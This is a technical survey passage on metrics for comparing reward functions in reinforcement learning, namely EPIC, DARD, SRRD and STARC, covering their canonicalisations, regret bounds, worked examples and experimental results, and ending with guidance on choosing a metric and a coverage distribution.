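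One of the rewards, designed to make EPIC fail, equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and random noise on all others. Three more were neural networks. The first was trained by regression on the shaped true reward for real transitions, the second in the same way but on shuffled transitions that match the random pairings EPIC uses, and the third on preferences between pairs of runs. The distances below use transitions from an agent acting at random.

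| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
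| Regression, real transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC assigns a distance of 0.690 to the network trained on real transitions, close to the 0.707 of unrelated rewards, even though agents trained with that network's reward do as well as agents trained on the shaped true reward. Pearson distance without canonicalisation is 0.642, so EPIC's canonicalisation made the result slightly worse. Impossible transitions are the cause, because EPIC's distance falls to 0.014 for the network trained on shuffled transitions, which include impossible ones.

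The effect is so large here because the network's inputs include the squared change in the other balls' positions between s and s'. This value is small in any real step but very large when EPIC pairs two unrelated states, so the network has to extrapolate far beyond its training data.

The Reacher result needs more caution. EPIC places the preference reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, at 0.165 against 0.182, although agents trained on the preference reward earned only 32.8 and those trained on the regression reward earned 82.3. With the reported standard errors of 0.004 and 0.011, the gap of 0.017 is only about one and a half times its own standard error. It seems safer to conclude that EPIC did not distinguish the two rewards than that it reliably ranks the worse one higher. DARD ranks them correctly, and its gap of 0.014 is nearly five standard errors. But the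 increase in distance from 0.050 to 0.064 gives little indication that the return falls by 60 per cent.

DARD also did well on a wider range of rewards. Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 Reacher rewards with random weights on distance to the target, size of action and a bonus for arriving. Rewards with a small DARD distance to the true reward generally led to high returns. The main exceptions had a large arrival bonus and little weight on distance. They were close to the true reward but gave the agent so little guidance that it had not learned the task by the end of training.

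Replacing the exact transition model with a learned one changed most distances very little. In Bouncing Balls, for example, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.028 to 0.029. In the videos on the project page of *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, the predicted and real arm positions nearly coincide, except in some fast movements. The learned model did distort the comparison when the transitions came from an expert, which keeps the arm near the target. There, a small error in the predicted position can move the tip across the boundary where the arrival bonus starts. This lowered the regression reward's distance from 0.184 to 0.143, making the reward look better than it was.

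### Where DARD is too sensitive

DARD subtracts the average reward of nearby transitions, so it keeps only local differences in reward, which are very small in some environments. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a goal in a maze 1 metre across, and the agent moves 1 centimetre per step. Neighbouring transitions then differ in reward by about 0.01. Random errors of 0.02 in a learned reward are small compared with the differences of up to 1 across the maze, but they are twice as large as the local differences that DARD keeps.

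Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, where Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC. A reward learned by regression was 0.015 from the true reward under EPIC and 0.195 under DARD. With transitions from an expert, the distances were 0.034 and 0.480. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, DARD's distances dropped to 0.016 and, with expert transitions, 0.048. The true reward in this maze doesn't depend on the next state, and the learned reward mostly doesn't either, so impossible next states distort EPIC's distances little.

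DARD's higher reading may be partly justified, since agents trained on the learned reward scored −8.0 in the original maze, against −4.7 for the true reward. Still, the experiment shows how much the result depends on the length of a time step, which is often chosen arbitrarily. This dependence also affects how to read the Reacher results, because Wulfe and colleagues lengthened the time step and added the arrival bonus there to make nearby rewards differ. DARD can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically, a defect the next section explains.

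### Recorded rewards with gaps

DARD assumes that someone can evaluate the reward on any transition the model generates. That may be impossible when the only rewards available are those recorded in a file. Some transitions are missing because they cannot happen, and others because nobody collected enough data. Nyanhongo and colleagues call both cases transition sparsity.

The usual sampling formula for EPIC sums the rewards of the transitions present but divides by the number there would be if none were missing. Each missing transition therefore counts as a reward of zero, and shaping no longer cancels. Suppose a state has potential 8 and four possible next states, but the data contain only one of the four transitions. The correction should add back 8, but it adds back only 8/4 = 2, which leaves −6 of shaping in the canonicalized reward.

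Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. Every transition has an underlying reward of 1, plus shaping from random potentials between −20 and 20. The canonical reward for going from state 1 to state 2 should be 0 whatever the potentials are. They computed it 1,000 times, with new potentials each time. The standard deviation of EPIC's value was 0 with all transitions recorded, 2.84 with about 33 per cent missing, and 7.36 with about 77 per cent missing. If the potentials are evenly spread over their range, the raw shaping on this transition has a standard deviation of about 12.9, so more than half of that remained under EPIC in the sparsest case. The values from DARD and SRRD both varied less.

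### Building the SRRD correction

SRRD starts from a mixture of EPIC and DARD:

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₂ the non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains every starting state in the data, and S₄ every state that follows one of them. These sets come from transitions that exist, so the averages are mostly computable. The drawback is that shaping does not fully cancel, because S₁ to S₄ are four different sets with different average potentials. What remains is

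γ²E[Φ(S₁)] − γE[Φ(S₂)] + γE[Φ(S₃)] − γ²E[Φ(S₄)].

To remove it, SRRD adds one more reward term for each set. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂.

| Added term | Potential of the starting states | Potential of the next states |
|---|---|---|
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | −γ²E[Φ(S₁)] | γ³E[Φ(S₅)] |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | γE[Φ(S₂)] | −γ²E[Φ(S₆)] |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | −γE[Φ(S₃)] | γ²E[Φ(S₆)] |
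| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | γ²E[Φ(S₄)] | −γ³E[Φ(S₅)] |

The middle column cancels the leftover shaping, and the right-hand column sums to zero. The cancellation is exact only if every reward in these averages is available. Some rewards for going from S₃ to S₆, or from S₄ to S₅, may be missing, because S₆ contains the states that follow S₂, and S₅ those that follow S₁. Others will always be present, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃. Any recorded transition from S₁ to S₅ is therefore also one from S₄ to S₅, and any from S₂ to S₆ is also one from S₃ to S₆.

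If every transition is available, so that all the sets coincide, then EPIC, DARD and SRRD give identical canonical rewards. SRRD therefore has no advantage in a small environment with a complete reward table, and it requires more computation than EPIC. With 100 transitions to canonicalise and 100 state and action pairs to average over, EPIC needs on the order of 10,000 reward values, while DARD and SRRD need on the order of a million.

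### What the error bounds assume

Nyanhongo and colleagues compare the methods by their relative shaping error, which is the non-constant shaping left after canonicalisation divided by an upper bound on the size of the unshaped canonical reward. If M is the largest potential in absolute value and Z is the largest unshaped reward, this error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC.

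The theorem applies to two samples of the same underlying reward that differ only in shaping and contain the same transitions. It also assumes that the samples contain almost all transitions whose next state follows from the starting state, so only mismatched pairs, such as DARD's move from S' to S'', can have gaps.

SRRD's bound is a third of EPIC's because more of its reward terms survive when all the mismatched pairs are missing. In the proof, every method can leave up to 2M of shaping. The proof divides this by 2Z for EPIC, 3Z for DARD and 6Z for SRRD, where the multiplier of Z is the number of surviving terms. A formula with more terms therefore gets a smaller bound even if it removes no more shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the order may not hold in practice, because the denominator is a generous upper limit.

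The proof contains a better argument for SRRD a few lines earlier, before it rounds γ up to 1. When all the mismatched pairs are missing, the leftover shaping is at most (1 + γ)M for EPIC, (γ + γ²)M for DARD and (γ² + γ³)M for SRRD. With γ = 0.7, the value in the paper's main experiments, these limits are 1.70M, 1.19M and 0.83M. With γ = 0.99, they are 1.99M, 1.97M and 1.95M, so SRRD has almost no advantage.

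SRRD also has a regret bound like EPIC's, with a factor of 32 instead of 16. One step of the proof treats the six sets of states as having the same distribution. This is true under full coverage, where SRRD is the same as EPIC, so the bound provides little information about sparse data.

### Tests with known answers

The main test used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and a simplified Bouncing Balls world of the same size. In each trial, Nyanhongo and colleagues created a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. They then sampled each separately with between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random agent. Averaged over 200 trials, SRRD approached 0 at lower coverage than DARD, and DARD generally did so at lower coverage than EPIC, though EPIC caught up as coverage grew. When the researchers allowed only moves to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10 per cent regardless of the number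 of runs. EPIC then did hardly better than a correlation of the raw rewards, while SRRD still did much better.

Part of EPIC's inaccuracy on sparse data comes from dividing by the wrong number. In a variant that divides each sum by the number of transitions recorded, all three methods were generally more accurate on sparse data, and SRRD was still the most accurate. This change is probably the first one to try when computing these distances from a dataset with missing transitions, since it requires no extra work.

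Another remedy is to use regression to predict the missing rewards from the recorded ones. This helped when the reward was a polynomial in the agent's coordinates but did harm when it was sinusoidal or random, because the regression could not learn the pattern. SRRD's advantage also depends on the two rewards differing by shaping. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all three methods performed about as badly as the raw correlation.

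A smaller experiment, with more worrying results, compared two shaped samples of a reward that AIRL had inferred from an agent's movements on a 15 by 15 grid. The distance should again be 0. Even with every feasible transition included, SRRD gave about 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.33. Across sampling methods, SRRD ranged from 0.56 to 0.64, and EPIC and DARD from 0.63 to 0.70. SRRD did best, but a reader who saw 0.58 without knowing the answer would conclude that the rewards had little in common. On data this sparse, it seems reasonable to rank several candidates with SRRD, but unwise to interpret a single value.

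### Recognising agents by their rewards

Nyanhongo and colleagues also asked whether a distance can identify which agent a reward came from. They collected behaviour from several kinds of agent, obtained a reward for each batch of runs, and labelled each new reward by a vote among the known rewards closest to it. The rewards were either specified by hand or inferred from behaviour by one of three methods: AIRL; maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which prefers rewards that leave the agent's behaviour as random as the data allow; and PTIRL, which looks for a reward that scores one agent's runs above the others'.

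The seven domains were the grid, Bouncing Balls, a drone battle, the video games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and the hospital records of 409 patients from the MIMIC-IV database. The selected accuracies, in per cent, include large gains for SRRD as well as defeats.

| Domain and source of reward | Raw correlation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
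| Drone battle, PTIRL | 52.5 | 63.7 | 65.1 | 78.3 |
| StarCraft II, game score | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| Grid, maximum entropy | 57.4 | 57.5 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| Drone battle, maximum entropy | 70.3 | 77.7 | 73.2 | 76.7 |
| StarCraft II, AIRL | 75.1 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Hospital records, PTIRL | 58.9 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 60.9 |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward. It was statistically significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 and than DARD in 24. The average gain is modest, at 3.8 percentage points over EPIC and 6.4 over the raw correlation. Nyanhongo and colleagues had added random shaping, the kind of difference SRRD is designed to remove, to the hand-specified rewards in three domains. They suggest that inferred rewards may also differ in ways other than shaping, which would explain why SRRD's lead is smaller on those rewards.

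The hospital result is weaker than it looks. SRRD assigned patients to one of five diagnosis groups with at best 63.3 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the largest group, which contains 187 of the 409 patients, would be right 46 per cent of the time. More generally, a distance that can identify where a reward came from does not necessarily predict how agents trained on that reward will behave. None of these experiments trained new agents on the rewards to check whether a smaller SRRD distance means less regret, a test that Wulfe and colleagues did run for DARD.

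### EPIC is still the usual choice

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the distances for evaluating learned rewards. Nobody seems to have published a successor to SRRD by late 2026, and several papers from that year still report EPIC. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* avoids impossible transitions because its shortcut for state-only rewards requires only the recorded runs.

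*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more exposed to this problem. It learns a separate reward network for each strategy it finds in the demonstrations, and uses EPIC to compare the networks with the true reward in Reacher and other tasks. In Reacher, single networks were far from the true reward, but taking the maximum over several of them reduced the distance. The paper's explanation is that each network penalises arm positions that belong to other strategies, while the true reward depends only on the distance from the fingertip to the target. That is plausible, but noise in the learned rewards for impossible arm movements could also raise these distances, and EPIC alone cannot separate the two causes.

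Impossible transitions matter less when both rewards are programs, because a program's values do not depend on training data. A program can still return odd values for them, such as a huge progress bonus when a robot arm teleports to its target. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between reward code written by a language model and each benchmark's own reward, on transitions from a competent agent. On ten robot-arm tasks, rewards from the four search methods had average distances between about 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four tasks with other simulated bodies, the averages were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

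EPIC could therefore separate purposeful rewards from random ones, but among the purposeful ones, closeness to the benchmark's reward did not predict how well the trained agents scored. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks. The rewards were code, so noise from learned networks cannot explain this result, and switching to DARD or SRRD would probably not have changed it much.

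## STARC: distances that bound regret from above and below

EPIC and DARD remove shaping and scale but not S'-redistribution, the third harmless rewrite. In an environment with known dynamics, they can therefore assign a nonzero distance to rewards that rank all policies alike. *STARC* (Skalse et al., 2024), short for STAndardised Reward Comparison, introduces a family of distances that remove all three. Every distance in the family bounds regret from above and below, which no earlier distance does.

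### Three choices

To build a STARC metric, the user picks three things.

1. A canonicalisation c, which rewrites each reward in a standard form. It must be linear, may change the reward only by shaping and redistribution, and must give two rewards the same form exactly when they differ only in those two ways.
2. A norm n, which measures the size of the standard form. Dividing by it removes the scale.
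3. A metric m, which measures how far apart the two results are. Any norm of the difference will do, and so will the angle between them.

In symbols, d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)). If c(R) is zero everywhere, s(R) is also zero.

EPIC has the same three-part structure. Its norm and metric would qualify, and only its canonicalisation falls short.

### Canonicalising with a value function

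The practical choice for c is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). Pick any policy, such as acting at random, and keep it fixed for all the rewards under comparison. Let V(s) be the expected return of that policy from state s under the reward R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' is a next state drawn from the real dynamics. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow that policy from the start. It doesn't depend on s', because the formula averages over next states.

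Shaping lowers the fixed policy's return from s by Φ(s), for the reason given in the first section, so V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s). For the shaped reward, VAL gives

E[R(s, a, S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) + γ(V(S') − Φ(S'))]

= E[R(s, a, S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) − V(s) + Φ(s) + γV(S') − γΦ(S')]

= E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')].

Redistribution drops out too, since both the formula and V use only expected rewards.

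Skalse and colleagues add that V could be computed in a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy. That seems to be a mistake, because although shaping would still cancel, a redistribution that averages to zero under the real dynamics might not do so under the other environment's dynamics, and would then change V. It is safer to compute V in the environment where the comparison applies.

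### The smallest equivalent reward

The other standard choice is the minimal canonicalisation, which picks the reward with the smallest norm among all those that differ from R by shaping and redistribution. For the L₂ norm (the square root of the sum of squares), exactly one reward always has the smallest norm. A reward function is a point in a space with one dimension per transition, and the changes that shaping and redistribution can make form a subspace. The minimal form is R minus its orthogonal projection onto that subspace.

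In the constructed two-state example from the EPIC section, the agent can go to either state at each step, γ is 0.5, and the reward is 1 for entering state 2 and 0 for entering state 1. A policy that acts at random has V = 1 in both states, so VAL gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for going to state 1 and 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 for going to state 2.

| Transition | Reward | VAL form | Minimal form |
|---|---|---|---|
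| 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The minimal form is the original reward plus shaping with Φ(1) = 1.2 and Φ(2) = 0.8. The squares of its rewards sum to 0.8, compared with 1 for the VAL form. Minimal forms lead to tighter regret bounds, but they are hard to compute in large environments, so they appear mostly in proofs.

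### Policies as points in a flat-sided shape

The first section represented each policy by a list of numbers recording how often it takes each action in each state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the geometry of these lists. The lists for all policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that never randomise. It has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Each reward function defines a direction across this shape, and a policy's expected return is how far along that direction it lies.

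If the agent in the two-state world starts in state 1, the polytope is a triangle.

| Corner | Return for entering state 2 | Return for changing state |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to state 2 and stay | 2 | 1 |
| Alternate | 1.33 | 2 |

Any part of a reward that is perpendicular to the plane of the triangle consists exactly of shaping and redistribution. It adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest of the reward is an arrow in the plane. Two rewards rank all policies alike if their arrows point the same way, and in reverse order if their arrows point in opposite directions. The minimal form of the second reward in the table is −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5. The two rewards' arrows are at right angles, because multiplying this entry by entry with the minimal form of the first gives 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, which sum to zero.

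Every STARC metric tracks this angle, to within constant factors.

### Bounds on regret from both sides

Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) for its return under R₂. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such replacements,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

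The left side is the loss under R₁, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get under R₁. If d is sound, a small distance guarantees that the loss is a small fraction of this gap.

A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such replacement has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

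A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards if all policies are equally good under each. If d is complete, a large distance guarantees that some change of policy does not lower expected return under R₂ but lowers it substantially under R₁.

These definitions cover every pair of policies, so they are stricter than comparing only the best policy for each reward. In the triangle, let R₁ reward entering state 2 and R₂ reward changing state. Alternating between states 1 and 2 is optimal under R₂ but earns 1.33 under R₁ instead of the maximum of 2, a loss of a third of the range. The loss is larger for two other policies that earn the same under R₂. Going to state 2 and staying there earns 1, and a policy halfway between staying in state 1 and alternating earns (0 + 2)/2 = 1. Under R₁, the first earns 2 and the second earns (0 + 1.33)/2 ≈ 0.67, so the loss is two thirds of the range.

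Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. To prove soundness, they show that if two standardised rewards are close, every policy's return is nearly the same under both. To prove completeness, they fit a small ball inside the polytope and find two policies across it that have equal return under R₂. The difference between these policies' returns under R₁ grows with the angle between the rewards.

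The distance is therefore zero if and only if the two rewards order all policies the same way. Any two distances that are both sound and complete also agree up to constant factors, since each is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the same worst-case loss.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody can improve on STARC metrics without giving up one of these properties. That is right for this definition of regret, but the result has limits. The theorems prove that U and L exist but don't give their values, so a distance of 0.2 doesn't translate into a percentage of lost return. STARC metrics are equivalent only up to constant factors, so two of them can differ on which of two candidates is closer to the true reward. Completeness guarantees only that *some* replacement loses return, so two rewards can be far apart and still share a best policy.

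This third point matters for rewards found by search, because a search can improve scores without reducing the distance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, over five rounds of revision on the robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance to the benchmark's reward fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

Someone who cares only about the best policy could use a weaker measure. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes measures that range from weak to strong. The best-response distance is at the weak end and counts only the true reward lost by acting optimally for the estimated reward. The strongest measures require the estimate to match the full structure of the true reward.

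### Why EPIC is neither sound nor complete

EPIC also has a regret bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend to all pairs of policies. But that bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward function, which can be large even when the agent has little to gain or lose.

In a constructed example, an agent is always in one of two rooms. At each step it presses a red or a blue button, and whichever it presses, it is equally likely to be in either room next. R₁ gives 1 if the room changed and −1 if it didn't, plus 0.1 for red and −0.1 for blue. R₂ is the same with the colours swapped.

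All eight transitions are equally likely. Each room's average reward is zero, so EPIC's canonicalisation changes nothing. On every transition the product of the two rewards is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the average square of each reward function is (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01. The correlation is 0.99/1.01 ≈ 0.98, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.10. But the agent can't influence the rooms, and their rewards average to zero, so only the buttons matter. R₂ gives more reward for the wrong one. With γ = 0.9, an agent trained on R₂ earns −1 under R₁, the worst possible return, when it could have earned 1.

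Reducing the button rewards to 0.01 also reduces the EPIC distance to 0.01, but the agent still loses as much as it possibly could. EPIC's own regret bound still holds because the absolute loss falls from 2 to 0.2. VAL averages out the room rewards, and the two rewards that remain are exact opposites, so the distance between them is the maximum.

Skalse and colleagues argue that the relative loss is what matters, since the absolute loss depends on an arbitrary scale. This is convincing for most learned or evolved rewards, which have no natural units. But if the rewards were sums of money, an owner might reasonably ignore a small absolute loss even if the relative loss were large.

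EPIC is also not complete, and unknown dynamics do not explain this, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies alike in every environment. The first section's two rewards that swap a 3 and a 1 are an example. With two states, two actions and γ = 0.5, suppose one action in state 1 gives 3 for staying and 1 for leaving under the first reward, the reverse under the second, and everything else gives zero. Over the eight transitions, the products of the canonical rewards sum to 2.5 and their squares to 7.5 and 5.5. The correlation is 2.5/√(7.5 × 5.5) ≈ 0.39, so the EPIC distance is about 0.55, whereas any STARC metric gives 0.

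### A large DARD distance between equivalent rewards

The impossible transitions in DARD's last term can make equivalent rewards look like opposites. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent cycles through three states, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, whichever of two actions it takes. Two reward functions both give zero on these moves. On impossible transitions, the first gives 1 for action a and 0 for action b, and the second does the reverse. Every policy earns zero under both, so the distance between them should be zero.

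The first two terms of DARD's correction use only possible moves, so they are zero here. The third term uses the reward for going from the successor of s to the successor of s'. If s' follows s, that move is also possible and its reward is zero. Otherwise the move is impossible and its reward averages 0.5 over the two actions, so with γ = 0.9, DARD subtracts 0.45.

| Transition | First reward after DARD | Second reward after DARD |
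|---|---|---|
| Possible (6 of 18) | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible, action a (6) | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 | 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 |
| Impossible, action b (6) | 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 |

If all 18 transitions are equally likely, the products of the paired deviations sum to −2.99, and the squared deviations sum to 3.01 for each reward. The correlation is therefore about −0.99, and the DARD distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

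This example depends on including impossible transitions in the coverage distribution. Wulfe and colleagues sampled real transitions in their experiments, and on real transitions both canonical rewards in this example are zero, so their correlation is undefined. Sampling real transitions doesn't remove the problem in general, though, because the last term can still use impossible transitions, as it did in the corridor.

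The last term also depends on s and s' jointly, in a way that no potential shaping can, so DARD's standard form may rank policies differently from the original reward. Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD when *STARC* appeared.

### 223 distances in random worlds

The correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and regret, mentioned earlier, comes from an experiment by Skalse and colleagues. They tested 223 pseudometrics on the same 49,152 pairs of rewards. Each simulated environment had 32 states, 4 actions, random dynamics and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew two random reward tables, often with added shaping or rescaling, moved from the first towards the second in 16 steps, and compared the first table with the one at each step. Without the intermediate tables, nearly all pairs would have been unrelated. For each pair, they calculated regret as the return lost under one reward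 by following the best policy for the other, divided by the range of possible returns, and averaged the two directions.

The table gives the correlation between distance and regret. The L₁ norm is the sum of absolute values. "VAL, shaping only" subtracts V(s) and adds γV(s') without averaging over next states, so it does not remove redistribution. The last two columns cover every combination of norm and metric that includes a normalisation step.

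| Canonicalisation | L₂ for both | L₁ for both | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

With L₂ as both the norm and the metric, as in the original EPIC and DARD, VAL does clearly better than either. VAL also beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of norm and metric when both used the same combination. But the choice of norm matters too. Switching EPIC from L₂ to L₁ closes almost half of its gap to VAL with L₂, and the best version of DARD does slightly better than VAL with L₂.

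The highest correlation, 0.876, belongs to a distance outside the STARC family. It measures the final difference with a weighted norm, which counts each transition in proportion to its probability and so ignores impossible ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this has much the same effect as removing redistribution. The last column may be the strongest practical argument for VAL, because a careless choice of norms can make the other distances useless, while VAL's correlation never falls below 0.707. Even so, the spread from 0.707 to 0.873 shows that distances can be "equivalent up to constants" and still have quite different correlations.

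The design probably favoured VAL, because the recipe for the dynamics leaves each action about 5 possible next states out of 32, so some 84 per cent of each reward table described impossible transitions. It may also have helped EPIC, because moving step by step from one table to the other changes possible and impossible entries at the same rate. The test measured regret only between best policies, whereas the theorems concern the worst pair. It supports VAL as a default in small, known environments, but provides weaker evidence about rewards with the regular structure that people or searches give them.

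### The price of a value function

Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement marginal and object to the extra computation. Comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid training policies, but VAL brings back an iterative calculation that can take about as much computation as training would. In a large environment, V requires a neural network.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding a good one, because it requires no exploration or policy improvement, and this partly answers the objection. With 100 states, V is the solution to 100 linear equations. V is also a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights reflect how often the fixed policy makes each transition. These weights are the same for every reward function, so in a small environment, someone comparing thousands of evolved candidates can compute them once. VAL also needs rewards only for transitions that can happen, which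 avoids the problem that motivated DARD.

The objection is stronger in large environments. An error in the estimated V acts as leftover shaping. It doesn't change how a canonicalised reward ranks policies, but the errors for two rewards will usually differ, which increases the estimated distance between equivalent rewards. EPIC avoids this by reusing one batch of samples. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 2, between a reward and its shaped version.

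The STARC theorems don't cover continuous environments. Their proofs repeatedly rely on all norms agreeing up to constant factors in a finite-dimensional space, which fails when there are infinitely many transitions. VAL can still be computed from samples in continuous environments, but the theorems' guarantees don't apply. No extension of the theorems to continuous spaces seems to have appeared by late 2026.

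### What theorists have done with STARC

STARC metrics have influenced theory more than everyday evaluation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses the minimal version, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1, to study how wrong an inferred reward can be when the learner has a slightly wrong model of the person it observes. If the discount factor or the dynamics the learner assumes are even slightly wrong, we cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

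This happens because shaping is harmless only for the right discount factor. Shaping with γ₁ equals shaping with γ₂ plus an extra term, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). A learner that assumes γ₁ can't detect the potential, so Φ can be large enough for the extra term to outweigh the true reward. The paper overstates a distance of 0.5 by describing it as nearly orthogonal. Under its formula, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while a right angle gives 0.707.

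Karwowski and colleagues use the angle to explain Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful when people optimise it. They trained agents on stand-ins for a true reward in a range of simulated worlds. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation continued. As a policy improves under the stand-in, it first moves through the polytope straight along the stand-in's arrow, which also raises the true return if the angle is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may lower the true return. They used this explanation to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall.

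## Choosing a metric, the transitions and the controls

The distance between two rewards depends on the formula, the transitions used to compare them, and how accurately a program estimates the result. It is best to settle all three before computing any distances, because anyone who tries several formulas on several sets of transitions will probably find a combination that makes their preferred reward look good.

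### Which metric

The choice of metric depends first on whether the environment's dynamics may change after the comparison. If they may, S'-redistribution is no longer harmless, and EPIC is the natural choice because it ignores only scaling and shaping. STARC and DARD results hold for one set of dynamics. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation, since anyone planning to use a reward in a new environment can compute the distance with that environment's dynamics. This works if a simulator of the new environment exists, but it doesn't help with unforeseen changes.

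The next question is whether the rewards can be trusted on transitions outside their data, which is usually true for a hand-written program but often not for a neural network.

Finally, the choice depends on whether you can accurately estimate the values that VAL, STARC's practical version, uses. This is easy with a few hundred states but hard in a large or continuous environment.

| Situation | Metric | Main weakness |
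|---|---|---|
| Dynamics may change, rewards reliable everywhere | EPIC | Can understate the share of return at stake |
| Dynamics fixed, values easy to compute | STARC with VAL | Holds only for those dynamics |
| Dynamics fixed, values hard to estimate, rewards reliable only near their data | DARD | Keeps only local differences in reward |
| Only recorded rewards, with gaps | SRRD | Better for ranking than for single values |
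| Dynamics may change, rewards unreliable off their data | None | Needs data from the new dynamics first |

EPIC distances run from 0 to 1, while STARC distances run from 0 to 2 if L₂ is both the norm and the metric. Skalse and colleagues describe how to put them on the same scale by subtracting from each VAL form its average over the coverage distribution, then taking the Pearson distance. The subtraction is harmless because the average is a constant. The result is half the STARC distance under an L₂ norm weighted by the coverage distribution.

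### Which transitions

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the coverage distribution matters in PointMaze, the task where an agent has to get around a wall. They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. The mixture had a 5 per cent chance of switching policy at each step, so it followed each one for about 20 steps at a time. The last column shows the true return of agents trained on each reward.

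| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance varies by less than a factor of two across the columns for the four learned rewards, and the rewards' ranking never changes. The simpler episode return correlation is much less stable. It puts the state-only AIRL reward 22 times as far from the true reward as the comparison-based one on random data, but only about 1.5 times as far on expert data.

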